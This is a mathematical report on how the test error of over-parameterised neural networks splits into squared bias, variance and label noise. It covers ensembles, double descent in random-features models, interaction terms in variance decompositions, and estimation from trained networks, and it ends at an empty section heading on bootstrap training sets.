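# Bias and variance in the test error of over-parameterised neural networks

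## How does the error at one test point split into bias and variance?

The bias–variance decomposition is an identity from statistics that separates the expected squared error of a trained predictor into squared bias, variance and label noise. It became standard in machine learning through *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992), which applied it to the small neural networks of the time. Squared bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of all the networks one training procedure could have produced, and variance is the error added by using only one of them. Training more networks and averaging their predictions therefore reduces variance but leaves squared bias unchanged.

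### Networks, random draws and squared error

A neural network is a function that turns an input $x$ into an output by way of many adjustable numbers. Its basic part is the unit, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function such as $\max(0,z)$. Units working side by side form a layer. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The lecture script *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) writes a network of depth $L$ as a nest of layers:

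$$f(x;\theta)=g_L\big(W_L\,g_{L-1}(\cdots g_1(W_1x+b_1)\cdots)+b_L\big)$$

Here the matrices $W$ hold the weights, the vectors $b$ hold the added constants, the functions $g$ are the nonlinearities, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights and constants together, the network's parameters. (Many texts call the added constants "biases". They have nothing to do with the bias in this report.)

Training starts from random weights, often drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $2/n_{\text{in}}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to each unit in the layer. Gradient descent then changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the average squared difference between outputs and targets on the training set. The training set is also random, because it is one of many samples of input–target pairs that could have come from the same source. New starting weights or a new sample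 would give a different trained network, and so a different prediction at the same test point.

A network is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly. The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size that allows an exact fit. In simple linear models, this happens when the number of parameters equals the number of training examples. Past the threshold, many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly but make different predictions on other inputs. Geman and colleagues compared this to fitting a polynomial whose degree exceeds the number of data points, where many curves pass through every point and the resulting curve can depend on the algorithm and its starting point.

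### The derivation at a fixed input

Let a fixed test point have input $x$ and target $y$. A network trained from random draws predicts $f$ at $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over everything random. The average target among all cases with input $x$ is $t=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$. Then $y=t+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, called the label noise. The label noise is zero when the input determines the target, and positive when, for example, a recorded speech sound could be either of two phonemes.

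The first step separates the noise from the rest. Since $y-f=(t-f)+\varepsilon$,

$$\mathbb{E}(y-f)^2=\mathbb{E}(t-f)^2+2\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(t-f)]+\sigma^2 .$$

The middle term vanishes because the test target was not used in training, so its noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $f$. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages, which is zero because $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]=0$. This step fails on training data. If a network fits a noisy training target exactly, then $f=t+\varepsilon$ at that point, the middle term is $-2\sigma^2$, and the total is zero however noisy the target is.

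The second step brings in the mean prediction $m=\mathbb{E}f$. Writing $t-f=(t-m)+(m-f)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}(t-f)^2=(t-m)^2+2(t-m)\,\mathbb{E}[m-f]+\mathbb{E}(m-f)^2 .$$

Now $t-m$ is a fixed number, so it comes out of the average, and what is left inside is $\mathbb{E}[m-f]=m-m=0$. Deviations above the mean prediction cancel deviations below it. Measuring the deviations from any other number would in general leave a cross term behind. Putting the two steps together:

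$$\mathbb{E}(y-f)^2=\underbrace{(m-t)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(f-m)^2}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{label noise}}$$

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove the identity in the same two steps. The proof assumes squared error, finite averages, and test noise that is independent of the trained predictor. It does not depend on whether the predictor is a neural network, how large it is or how well it trains.

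Textbooks usually average only over training sets. For networks, the average can also include the starting weights, and *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) defines the mean prediction over both the training set and the random seed. The algebra is the same either way, but $m$ and the variance depend on the choice, which is why the variance later needs splitting by source.

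Noise in the *training* targets enters the formula through the variance. Geman and colleagues considered a predictor that passes through every noisy training value. At the training inputs, its average over data sets is correct, so its squared bias there is zero and its variance equals the noise variance. They compared it with a fixed function chosen without looking at the data, which has no variance but most likely a large squared bias.

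### A worked example

Suppose the target is 1.0, with no label noise, and training produces one of four equally likely networks.

| Network | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The mean prediction is 0.7, so the squared bias is $(0.7-1.0)^2=0.09$. The variance is 0.02, and the two add up to the average error of 0.11. Network C has an error of only 0.01, lower than the mean prediction's error of 0.09. This is consistent with the identity, which applies to the average over networks, so a single network can have a lower error by chance.

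### What averaging several networks can gain

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. Take $E$ networks, each with its own independent starting weights and its own independent training set, and call the average of their predictions $F_E$. Its expected value is still $m$, because averaging copies of a random quantity does not move its mean. Its variance is

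$$\operatorname{Var}(F_E)=\frac{1}{E^2}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\operatorname{Var}(f_e)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{E},$$

since independent networks contribute no covariances to the sum. The expected error of the ensemble is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}(y-F_E)^2=(m-t)^2+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{E}+\sigma^2 .$$

In the worked example, an ensemble of two networks reduces the expected error from 0.11 to 0.10, and an ensemble of ten reduces it to 0.092. Adding more networks can't reduce it below 0.09, because an ensemble can remove at most the variance, which is 18% of the error here. If the squared bias were 0.02 and the variance 0.09, ten networks would reduce the error from 0.11 to 0.029.

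Rearranging the same equation gives the error of a very large ensemble as the mean error of its members minus their variance. *Neural network ensembles* uses this form to argue for members that are accurate but disagree with each other. Disagreement helps only if the members stay accurate. In experiments in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), ensembles of small networks had more diverse members than ensembles of larger networks but performed worse, because the larger networks individually had lower bias and variance.

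Independence is the hard condition to meet, because in practice the members often share one training set and differ only in their seeds. Averaging then shrinks only the part of the variance that comes from the seeds, and the error due to that particular training set remains. The spread among such members is also a poor guide to their error. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* points out that this spread is on average no larger than the full variance and carries no information about the bias, which all the members share. If four networks all predicted 0.7 in the example above, their spread would be zero, but each would be wrong by 0.3.

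### Several outputs at once

A classifier usually returns one number per class, often a set of probabilities. The label is then a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. Applying the identity to each component and adding the results gives

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y-f\rVert^2=\lVert m-t\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert f-m\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert y-t\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared components. Suppose the label is $(1,0,0)$ and two equally likely networks predict $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$ and $(0.8,0.1,0.1)$. The mean prediction is $(0.7,0.2,0.1)$. The squared bias is $0.09+0.04+0.01=0.14$, the variance is 0.02, and the average of the two errors, 0.26 and 0.06, is 0.16 as it should be.

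For one-hot labels, $t$ is the vector of true class probabilities $p_k$ at that input, and the label noise is $1-\sum_k p_k^2$. The noise is zero when the image's class is certain and 0.5 when two classes are equally likely. Experimenters rarely know these probabilities, so they use the observed label in place of $t$, which adds any label noise to the measured squared bias.

Most classifiers are trained on cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, while their users care about the error rate, the fraction of answers that are wrong. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) notes that neither splits into a sum of bias and variance as cleanly as squared error does. It also proves that the error rate is at most four times the expected squared error when the outputs are probabilities. This bound is loose, since an expected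 squared error of 0.16 guarantees only an error rate of at most 64%. The result about ensembles also depends on the loss. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022) shows that averaging predictions leaves the bias unchanged under squared error but can raise or lower it for losses in general.

### Averages over a test set

The decomposition so far applies to a single input, but published figures are nearly always averages over a test set. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the mean error equals the mean squared bias plus the mean variance plus the mean label noise. *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) uses this averaged form.

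Averaging over test points hides the balance between bias and variance at each point. The test point from the worked example has squared bias 0.09 and variance 0.02, while a second point has squared bias 0.01 and variance 0.10. Both have an error of 0.11. Their average squared bias is 0.05 and their average variance is 0.06, a nearly even split that neither point has. An ensemble of ten independent networks would reduce the error to 0.02 at the second point, but only to 0.092 at the first.

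In this report, "bias dominates" means that squared bias exceeds variance, either at a given test point or on average over a test set. The comparison excludes label noise. Where bias dominates, even an unlimited ensemble removes less than half of the error above the label noise. The pointwise and average comparisons can give different results. For example, if ten test points each have variance 0.02, and squared bias is 0.01 at nine of them and 0.50 at the tenth, then bias dominates on average (0.059 against 0.02), but variance exceeds squared bias at nine of the ten points.

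Geman and colleagues saw this kind of unevenness in a problem with two-dimensional inputs, which let them map the result. They trained networks with five hidden units on 100 independent training sets to classify points as above or below a wavy line, with some of the labels ambiguous. Averaged over the input region, variance was about 0.13 and squared bias about 0.05. The mean prediction was close to the truth over most of the region but missed systematically at the left and right edges and at the peaks and valleys of the wave.

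### The identity and the trade-off

The 1992 paper is best known for the stronger claim that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." The argument is that a predictor flexible enough to approximate many functions must also be sensitive to the particular sample it was trained on, so enlarging a network should lower its bias and raise its variance. Test error would then follow a U-shaped curve as networks grow, falling at first as bias falls, then rising once the increase in variance outweighs the drop in bias.

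The identity does not imply that lowering squared bias must raise variance. It sets the sum of the terms equal to the error for one training procedure. A fall in squared bias would force a rise in variance if the error stayed constant from one procedure to the next, but nothing holds it constant. A wider network could move from squared bias 0.09 and variance 0.02 to 0.04 and 0.01, and the identity would hold exactly in both cases. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, makes this point against many textbooks. Published work still conflates the trade-off with the decomposition. Bandeira and colleagues, for example, call the trade-off "a fundamental identity of squared-error prediction", although they then prove the decomposition.

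The trade-off can be proved for some methods. One is ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. The formulas that Bandeira and colleagues give for its coefficients show that squared bias rises and variance falls as the penalty grows. For the width of a neural network, the trade-off is an empirical claim, and the original evidence for it was mixed. Geman and colleagues found that bias fell and variance rose with more hidden units on the ambiguous version of the wavy-line task. On handwritten digits, however, variance dipped at the largest widths, which they attributed to convergence problems and perhaps to stopping the training early. Their largest digit network was already over-parameterised by a simple count, with about 6,400 parameters and only 2,000 target values to fit (200 images with ten outputs each). Neal reads the dip as evidence against the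 claim and finds a similar decline in the unambiguous wavy-line task. When Neal and colleagues repeated the measurement with far wider networks, squared bias and variance both fell as width grew.

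## Which sources of randomness does the variance term contain?

The mean prediction can be an average over starting weights, training sets or both. Error from a source left out of the average counts as squared bias instead of variance. The error of the same trained networks can therefore be mostly bias or mostly variance, depending on what the average includes.

### The law of total variance

Let $W$ be the starting weights, $S$ the training set, and $m_S=\mathbb{E}[f\mid S]$ the average prediction over starting weights for one training set. An unlimited ensemble trained on $S$ would predict $m_S$. A single prediction differs from the overall mean prediction $m$ by $(f-m_S)+(m_S-m)$. Squaring this and averaging removes the cross term, as in the derivation of the identity, because $f-m_S$ averages to zero within each training set. The result is the law of total variance:

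$$\operatorname{Var}(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[\operatorname{Var}(f\mid S)\big]}_{\text{initialisation variance}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_S(m_S)}_{\text{sampling variance}}$$

Initialisation variance is the spread in predictions among networks that share a training set but have different starting weights, averaged over training sets. Sampling variance is the spread between training sets after averaging the predictions over infinitely many starting weights. Neal and colleagues used this split in their 2018 measurements.

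Suppose the target is 1.0, with no label noise, and two seeds each train a network on two training sets.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Training set B | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Mean over training sets | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The mean prediction is 0.9, so the squared bias is 0.01. The four predictions differ from this mean by 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the variance is 0.05. Within each training set, both predictions differ from their mean by 0.1, so the initialisation variance is 0.01. The training-set means, 0.7 and 1.1, differ from the overall mean by 0.2, so the sampling variance is 0.04.

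Now hold the training set fixed and average over seeds alone. Set A has a squared bias of $(0.7-1.0)^2=0.09$ and set B has $(1.1-1.0)^2=0.01$, for an average of 0.05. The variance is 0.01 in both. The total error is still 0.06, but variance made up five-sixths of it before and squared bias makes up five-sixths of it now. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_S(m_S-t)^2=(m-t)^2+\operatorname{Var}_S(m_S),$$

so fixing the training set moves exactly the sampling variance, here 0.04, into squared bias.

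Averaging networks trained from many seeds on the same data can remove at most 0.01 of the error, whereas averaging over new training sets as well can remove 0.05. A researcher with only set A would find a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, and could not tell how much of the 0.09 came from an unlucky training sample.

### Random design and fixed design

In a random design, each new training set has new inputs and new labels. In a fixed design, the inputs stay the same and only the noise in the labels changes. Fixed design suits experiments in which the researcher chooses the inputs, such as drug doses.

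Variation caused by the training inputs counts as variance under random design but as squared bias under fixed design. In several neural network papers, the starting weights also stay fixed while the labels are redrawn, so the variation from the weights moves to squared bias too. In the example above, suppose that sets A and B have different inputs and noise-free labels. Redrawing the labels then changes nothing, so each prediction equals its mean, the variance is zero, and the whole error of 0.06 is squared bias.

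| Draws included in the average | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and training set | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Starting weights only | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Training set only | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Label noise only, with noise-free labels | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Each row adds up to 0.06. (Some theory of very wide, deep networks averages over the weights alone, as in the second row.)

*Memorizing without overfitting* objects to fixed design because it holds the training inputs fixed while the test inputs still vary. The training and test inputs then effectively come from different distributions, and this mismatch adds to the bias. Although the algebra is correct, fixed design is therefore awkward for studying how well a network handles new inputs.

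### The random-features model

Most exact results about these components come from a simplified two-layer network called the random-features model. Its first layer keeps its random starting weights, and training adjusts only the last layer:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{p}a_i\,g\!\left(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The input $x$ has $d$ components, each $w_i$ is a random vector, $g$ is a nonlinear function, and $p$ is the width. Ridge regression on $n$ training examples sets the coefficients $a_i$. When many exact fits exist and the ridge penalty is close to zero, it gives the one with the smallest coefficients.

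The model is linear in its coefficients, so the fit has a closed-form solution that theorists can study with random matrix theory. The width can also grow while the data stay the same, whereas adding a parameter to ordinary linear regression means adding an input variable. The random vectors $w_i$ correspond to a network's initial weights. The model includes no feature learning, so it best matches lazy training, in which a network's internal features barely change from their initial values.

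In the calculations below, $n$, $d$ and $p$ grow together at fixed ratios. The training inputs $X$ are independent random numbers. The target is a linear function of the input, and the training labels are the target plus noise $\varepsilon$.

### Why the error peaks at the interpolation threshold

With a nonlinear $g$, the random-features model can fit its training data exactly once $p$ reaches $n$. If the ridge penalty is negligible, the model's test error grows without limit as $p$ approaches $n$ from either side. The error's rise and second fall as $p$ increases are known as double descent.

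The cause is easiest to see in ordinary linear regression, where the number of parameters equals the number of inputs. Write $r=d/n$ for the number of parameters per training example, let the target have variance 1 apart from noise, and let the label noise have variance $\sigma^2$. For a linear target, *Memorizing without overfitting* gives the variance as

$$\frac{\sigma^2 r}{1-r}\ \text{ for } r<1,\qquad \frac{r-1}{r^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{r-1}\ \text{ for } r>1.$$

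With $\sigma^2=0.1$, the variance is 0.1 at $r=0.5$, 9.9 at $r=0.99$ and 0.35 at $r=2$. Squared bias is zero below the threshold and $(r-1)^2/r^2$ above it, so it is 0.25 at $r=2$ and never diverges.

Regression estimates a slope along each direction in input space by dividing how much the labels vary with that direction by how widely the training inputs spread along it. Near $r=1$, there is nearly always some direction in which the training inputs hardly spread. Dividing by this tiny spread turns a little label noise into a huge slope, so a test point far out in that direction gets a very inaccurate prediction. In the simulations, the training data's spread along the worst-sampled direction was 0.7 times that of the test data below the threshold, about 0.006 times at the threshold, and 1.9 times above it. When there are more directions than examples, regression gives the unsampled directions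 a slope of zero. This causes bias, but the sampled directions have enough spread to keep their slopes moderate.

The same thing happens in the space of features in the random-features model, except that this model's error peaks even with perfect labels. Linear regression on a linear target has no peak without label noise, as the formula shows when $\sigma^2=0$. d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, attribute the noiseless peak to the nonlinearity $g$, which prevents the features from reproducing the linear target exactly. The part they miss behaves like noise when the model fits every training point exactly.

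### Splitting the variance in sequence

d'Ascoli and colleagues divided the variance of the random-features model into three parts by averaging out the sources one at a time. Their noise variance is the spread from redrawing the label noise while the inputs and first-layer weights stay fixed. They then average over label noise and redraw the weights, which gives their initialisation variance. Finally they average over the weights too and redraw the inputs, which gives their sampling variance. These last two names cover less than the initialisation and sampling variance defined above, because the label noise has already gone into a separate term.

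With a vanishing ridge penalty, d'Ascoli and colleagues found that noise variance and initialisation variance both diverge at the threshold $p=n$ and then fall. Sampling variance and squared bias stay finite, with a kink at the threshold, and are constant beyond it. Extra width past the threshold therefore reduces test error only by reducing noise variance and initialisation variance. As $p/n$ grows to infinity, initialisation variance falls to zero in inverse proportion to the width, but some noise variance remains. A larger ridge penalty smooths out both the divergence and the kink.

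These formulas come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that lacks a rigorous proof, but they closely matched numerical estimates with only 200 input dimensions. The model's behaviour also carried over in part to real networks. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained five-layer networks to sort images from CIFAR-10, a standard photograph dataset, into two groups. Close to the lazy limit, the error rate of an ensemble of 20 seeds was roughly flat past the threshold, as the model predicts. Further from that limit, the error rate dipped near the threshold and then rose.

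### Interactions between weights and data

The law of total variance can also condition on the starting weights instead of the training set. The two choices can give opposite accounts of the same predictions. Consider a second example:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set A | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Training set B | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Mean over training sets | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

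The variance of the predictions is 0.04. Grouping them by training set gives equal group means, so the sampling variance is zero and all 0.04 is initialisation variance. Grouping them by seed also gives equal group means, but now all 0.04 is variance across training sets. The prediction depends on the combination of seed and training set, and neither has an effect on average by itself.

Statisticians call this an interaction. With two sources, the split that treats them alike is

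$$V_W=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid W]\big),\qquad V_S=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid S]\big),\qquad V_{WS}=\operatorname{Var}(f)-V_W-V_S .$$

$V_W$ and $V_S$ are the effects of each source alone, and $V_{WS}$ is their interaction, which is never negative. Sampling variance is $V_S$, and initialisation variance is $V_W+V_{WS}$. In the first example, predictions with seed 2 were always 0.2 higher than with seed 1, so the interaction was zero and initialisation variance measured the effect of the seed alone. In the second example, initialisation variance consisted entirely of the interaction.

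In *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Adlam and Pennington (2020) extended this split to three sources by separating the training set into inputs and label noise. This gives seven components: one for each source, one for each pair, and one for all three. They proved that this is the only split that treats the sources alike and in which, for any group of sources, the components involving only those sources add up to the variance left after averaging over the others.

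They then calculated each component for the random-features model. Label noise alone contributes nothing to the variance, and neither does its interaction with the weights. A label error affects the prediction through the input it belongs to, and averaging over all possible inputs cancels the effect. With no ridge penalty, the remaining components behave as follows.

| Component | At the threshold | With unlimited features |
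|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | Finite | Remains |
| $V_W$ (weights alone) | Finite | Vanishes |
| $V_X$ (inputs alone) | Finite | Remains |
| $V_{X\varepsilon}$ (inputs and label noise) | Finite | Remains |
| $V_{WX}$ (weights and inputs) | Diverges | Vanishes |
| $V_{WX\varepsilon}$ (all three) | Diverges | Vanishes |

The last column follows from what happens as the number of features grows. Predictions come to depend only on a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs by averaging over the random features. With infinitely many features, this average converges to a fixed value, so the draw of the weights $W$ no longer matters and every component involving $W$ disappears.

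Only two interactions, $V_{WX}$ and $V_{WX\varepsilon}$, diverge at the threshold, and both involve the weights and the inputs. $V_{WX}$ does not depend on label noise, so the peak exists even with perfect labels. Label noise makes the peak higher through $V_{WX\varepsilon}$.

### The objection to naming components in sequence

The two calculations agree on total bias and total variance. In the notation of Adlam and Pennington, the noise variance of d'Ascoli and colleagues is $V_{X\varepsilon}+V_{WX\varepsilon}$, their initialisation variance is $V_W+V_{WX}$, and their sampling variance is $V_X$. Noise variance and initialisation variance diverge because each includes one of the two interaction terms that diverge.

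Adlam and Pennington object to the names "noise variance" and "initialisation variance". The divergence in the noise variance disappears if one averages over starting weights, which is odd for a quantity meant to measure the effect of noisy labels. Likewise, averaging over training sets removes the divergence in the initialisation variance. They make the same objection to the split used by Neal and colleagues. That split conditions on the training set, which puts the peak in the variance due to optimisation, whereas conditioning on the starting weights would have put it in the variance due to sampling.

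The objection is about interpretation, because these quantities are all exactly defined. Sequential terms are still useful for describing the effect of a specific intervention. Training an unlimited ensemble on one training set removes $V_W+V_{WX}+V_{WX\varepsilon}$, which is the initialisation variance as defined by the law of total variance. But it would be wrong to conclude that the starting weights alone cause this variance, or that new training data could not reduce it.

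Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, reached the same conclusion independently for a simpler network. Its first layer compresses $d$ inputs into $p\le d$ features by a random orthogonal projection, with no nonlinearity, and ridge regression trains the second layer. They derived a rigorous formula for each component in the limit of large $n$, $d$ and $p$. One of their plotted settings has $p=0.8d$, a target of variance 1, label noise of variance 0.09 and a ridge penalty of 0.01. At the threshold, their formulas then give the following values:

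| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| Inputs alone | 0.14 |
| Weights alone | 0.13 |
| Inputs and label noise | 0.17 |
| Weights and inputs | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.24 |
| Total variance | 1.47 |

Squared bias is about 0.08. The interaction between weights and inputs makes up more than half of the variance and is about six times as large as the effect of the weights alone. As the ridge penalty goes to zero, this interaction and the three-way interaction both grow without bound, as in the nonlinear model.

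Lin and Dobriban also compared different orders of averaging. Taking out label noise first, then the inputs, attributes a variance of 0.94 to the inputs and 0.13 to the weights. If the weights are taken out before the inputs instead, the weights account for 0.92 and the inputs for 0.14. The difference comes entirely from the interaction between inputs and weights, 0.79, which is counted with whichever of the two comes first.

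In this linear model, extra features remove the effect of the weights sooner. Once $p=d$, the first layer only rotates the inputs. Rotation does not change ridge regression's predictions, so all variance components involving the weights are exactly zero.

### Which averages remove the peak

Interactions change the arithmetic of ensembles. Suppose one draws $k_W$ sets of starting weights and $k_S$ training sets, trains a network on every combination, and averages all $k_Wk_S$ predictions. Adlam and Pennington show that the variance becomes

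$$\frac{V_W}{k_W}+\frac{V_X+V_{\varepsilon}+V_{X\varepsilon}}{k_S}+\frac{V_{WX}+V_{W\varepsilon}+V_{WX\varepsilon}}{k_Wk_S}.$$

The last fraction contains both diverging components, so increasing either $k_W$ or $k_S$ shrinks the peak. Averaging over an unlimited number of seeds removes the peak even if all the networks share one training set. In the second numerical example above, averaging two seeds on set A removes all of the variance and gives 0.9, as does averaging seed 1 over the two sets.

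For a given number of networks, the best ratio $k_S/k_W$ is $(V_X+V_\varepsilon+V_{X\varepsilon})/V_W$. Extra seeds are usually the better use of computation in narrow models, but extra training sets help more in wide models because $V_W is small there. The calculation assumes that each training set is a new independent sample. Anyone with several such samples could usually train on all of them together instead, which the formula does not account for.

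The results for ensembles also help explain the effect of width in this model. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that, past the threshold, an ensemble of infinitely many models has the same test error as a single model with infinitely many features, because both average over ever more random features and approach the same kernel predictor. Below the threshold, the ensemble has a higher error because it combines narrow models and so behaves like a kernel predictor with a stronger ridge penalty.

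### Why papers disagreed about whether bias diverges

Published calculations for these models disagree about squared bias. In some it diverges at the interpolation threshold, in others it falls to a minimum there and then stays constant, and in others it keeps falling. Rocks and Mehta (2022), in *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features*, contrast Ba and colleagues, who found that bias diverges, with Lin and Dobriban, who found that it does not, and attribute the conflict to differences in definition.

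Ba and colleagues used a fixed design, as did Mei and Montanari in their study of the random-features model. In the symmetric notation, where $B$ is the squared bias after averaging over all sources, the squared bias in both studies is $B+V_W+V_X+V_{WX}$, which diverges because it contains $V_{WX}$. Lin and Dobriban, Adlam and Pennington, and d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged over weights, inputs and label noise before squaring, so their squared bias is $B$. Rocks and Mehta averaged over training sets but kept the first-layer weights fixed, so their squared bias is $B+V_W$, which stays finite at the threshold and continues to fall beyond it.

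The differences can be large, for example in a random-features model with no nonlinearity, four input dimensions per training example, a linear target of variance 1 and no label noise. The formulas of Rocks and Mehta give the total error and the squared bias with fixed weights. The last column also averages over the weights.

| Features per training example | Total error (all squared bias under fixed design) | Squared bias, weights fixed | Squared bias, everything averaged |
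|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.25 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The models and their errors are the same in every row. With no label noise, the fixed-design variance is zero at every width, so the peak appears to be bias. When the average is over all sources of randomness, the squared bias is constant past the threshold and the entire peak is variance.

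*Memorizing without overfitting*, also by Rocks and Mehta, argues for keeping the weights fixed because a user has one network with one set of random features, whereas averaging over the weights gives the bias of an ensemble. Averaging also leads to the strange conclusion that extra features stop improving what the model can express once it reaches the threshold. Adlam and Pennington prefer to average over all the sources of randomness, because the resulting bias does not depend on any particular draw and therefore reflects the assumptions built into the method. Their choice has a practical advantage for real networks, because training changes the first layer too, so the starting weights are not a permanent part of the model and can be redrawn by changing the seed.

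Which term is larger also depends on this choice. In the model in the table, with everything averaged, variance exceeds squared bias up to three features per training example, and squared bias is larger beyond that. With the weights fixed, the change comes at 2.5 features per example. Under fixed design, the error is all bias at every width.

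## How are the two terms estimated from trained networks?

An experimenter can train only some of the networks that a training procedure could produce, so estimates of squared bias and variance contain errors. Training more networks reduces some of these errors but not those that come from the data.

### The procedure

1. Decide which random draws to average over, since this determines what counts as variance.
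2. Draw a training set and a seed for the starting weights, then train a network. Repeat with new draws until there are $E$ networks, keeping the architecture and training settings the same.
3. Record each network's prediction $f_e$ at every test point.
4. At each test point, compute the average prediction $F_E$ and the two estimates below.
5. Average the estimates over the test set if only the overall balance matters.

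Suppose for now that the networks are independent and that the average target $t$ is known. The unbiased estimate of the variance, meaning one that is correct on average, is

$$s^2=\frac{1}{E-1}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(f_e-F_E)^2 .$$

The divisor is $E-1$ because $F_E$ is closer to the sampled predictions than the true mean prediction $m$ is, so dividing by $E$ would give only $(E-1)/E$ of the variance on average.

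The plain estimate of squared bias is $(F_E-t)^2$. It is too large, because $F_E$ is itself random and has variance $\operatorname{Var}(f)/E$:

$$\mathbb{E}(F_E-t)^2=(m-t)^2+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{E}.$$

With a true squared bias of 0.01, a variance of 0.04 and two networks, the plain estimate of squared bias averages $0.01+0.02=0.03$. If the experimenter also divides by $E$ when estimating the variance, the variance estimate averages 0.02. The two estimates still add up to the correct total of 0.05, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the error. Squared bias would appear larger than variance, although the variance is really four times the squared bias.

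The remedy is to subtract the estimated excess:

$$\widehat{\text{bias}^2}=(F_E-t)^2-\frac{s^2}{E}.$$

*Who can sample forever?* (2026), a paper on linear regression with quantum computers, derives both the excess and this correction, and the algebra is the same for neural networks. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) subtract $s^2$ from the average squared error of the individual networks, which gives the same number.

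With two networks, the corrected estimate simplifies to $(f_1-t)(f_2-t)$, the product of their errors. The errors are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, which is the squared bias $(m-t)^2$. Although squared bias can't be negative, the estimate is negative when one network predicts too high and the other too low. These negative values should stay in an average over test points, because replacing them with zero would make the average too large again.

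As with squared error, the naive estimates for the error rate are biased. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996) found this bias in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* and showed how to correct it.

### Label noise in the measured bias

The correction assumes a known $t$, but a test set usually has just one observed label per input, $y=t+\varepsilon$. The corrected estimate, averaged over possible labels, is $(m-t)^2+\sigma^2$, so it counts the label noise as squared bias. Training more networks doesn't remove the noise, because every network's error contains the same $\varepsilon$. The variance estimate is unaffected because it doesn't use the label.

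For example, suppose an input belongs to the first of two classes with probability 0.8, and every network predicts $(1,0)$. The true squared bias is $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$. The measured squared bias is 0 if the observed label is the first class and 2 if it is the second. Its average is $0.2\times 2=0.40$, which is the true 0.08 plus label noise of 0.32. The measured value can therefore be too low or too high at a single test point, but its average over a test set is too high.

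Neal and colleagues acknowledge that using the observed labels assumes they are noiseless, and describe the practice as standard. Yang and colleagues define squared bias relative to the observed label, so their squared-bias figures include label noise. Separating squared bias from label noise would take several independent labels for the same input.

### Disjoint training sets

Independent networks need independent training sets, which are hard to get from one fixed dataset. Yang and colleagues split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 at random into two halves of 25,000 and trained one network on each. Their main experiment used ResNet34, a 34-layer image classifier, at different widths. They computed $s^2$ from the two networks at each test point and averaged the estimates over three random splits, which took six networks per width.

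The two halves share no images, so the variance estimate within each split is unbiased for training sets of that size. The three splits reuse the same 50,000 images, so their estimates are not independent. Averaging them reduces the random error, but by less than averaging estimates from three new datasets would. With only one network trained on each half, the design also can't separate initialisation variance from sampling variance.

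The main drawback of splitting the training data in half is that the estimates describe a network trained on 25,000 images, while a user would normally train on all 50,000. When Yang and colleagues used smaller training sets of 10,000 and 2,500 images, both squared bias and variance rose, so estimates from the halves are probably too high for the full dataset. A smaller training set is also easier to fit exactly, which moves the interpolation threshold to a narrower network. Using more disjoint sets makes these problems worse because each set has to be smaller.

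Yang and colleagues checked the random error by dividing the data into two parts and repeating the whole measurement on each. The results differed by 0.6% for squared bias and 3% for variance, averaged over widths. This agreement is good, but it applies to averages over a test set, not to single test points. The check also can't detect errors that affect both parts equally, such as label noise or the effect of smaller training sets.

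### Bootstrap training sets

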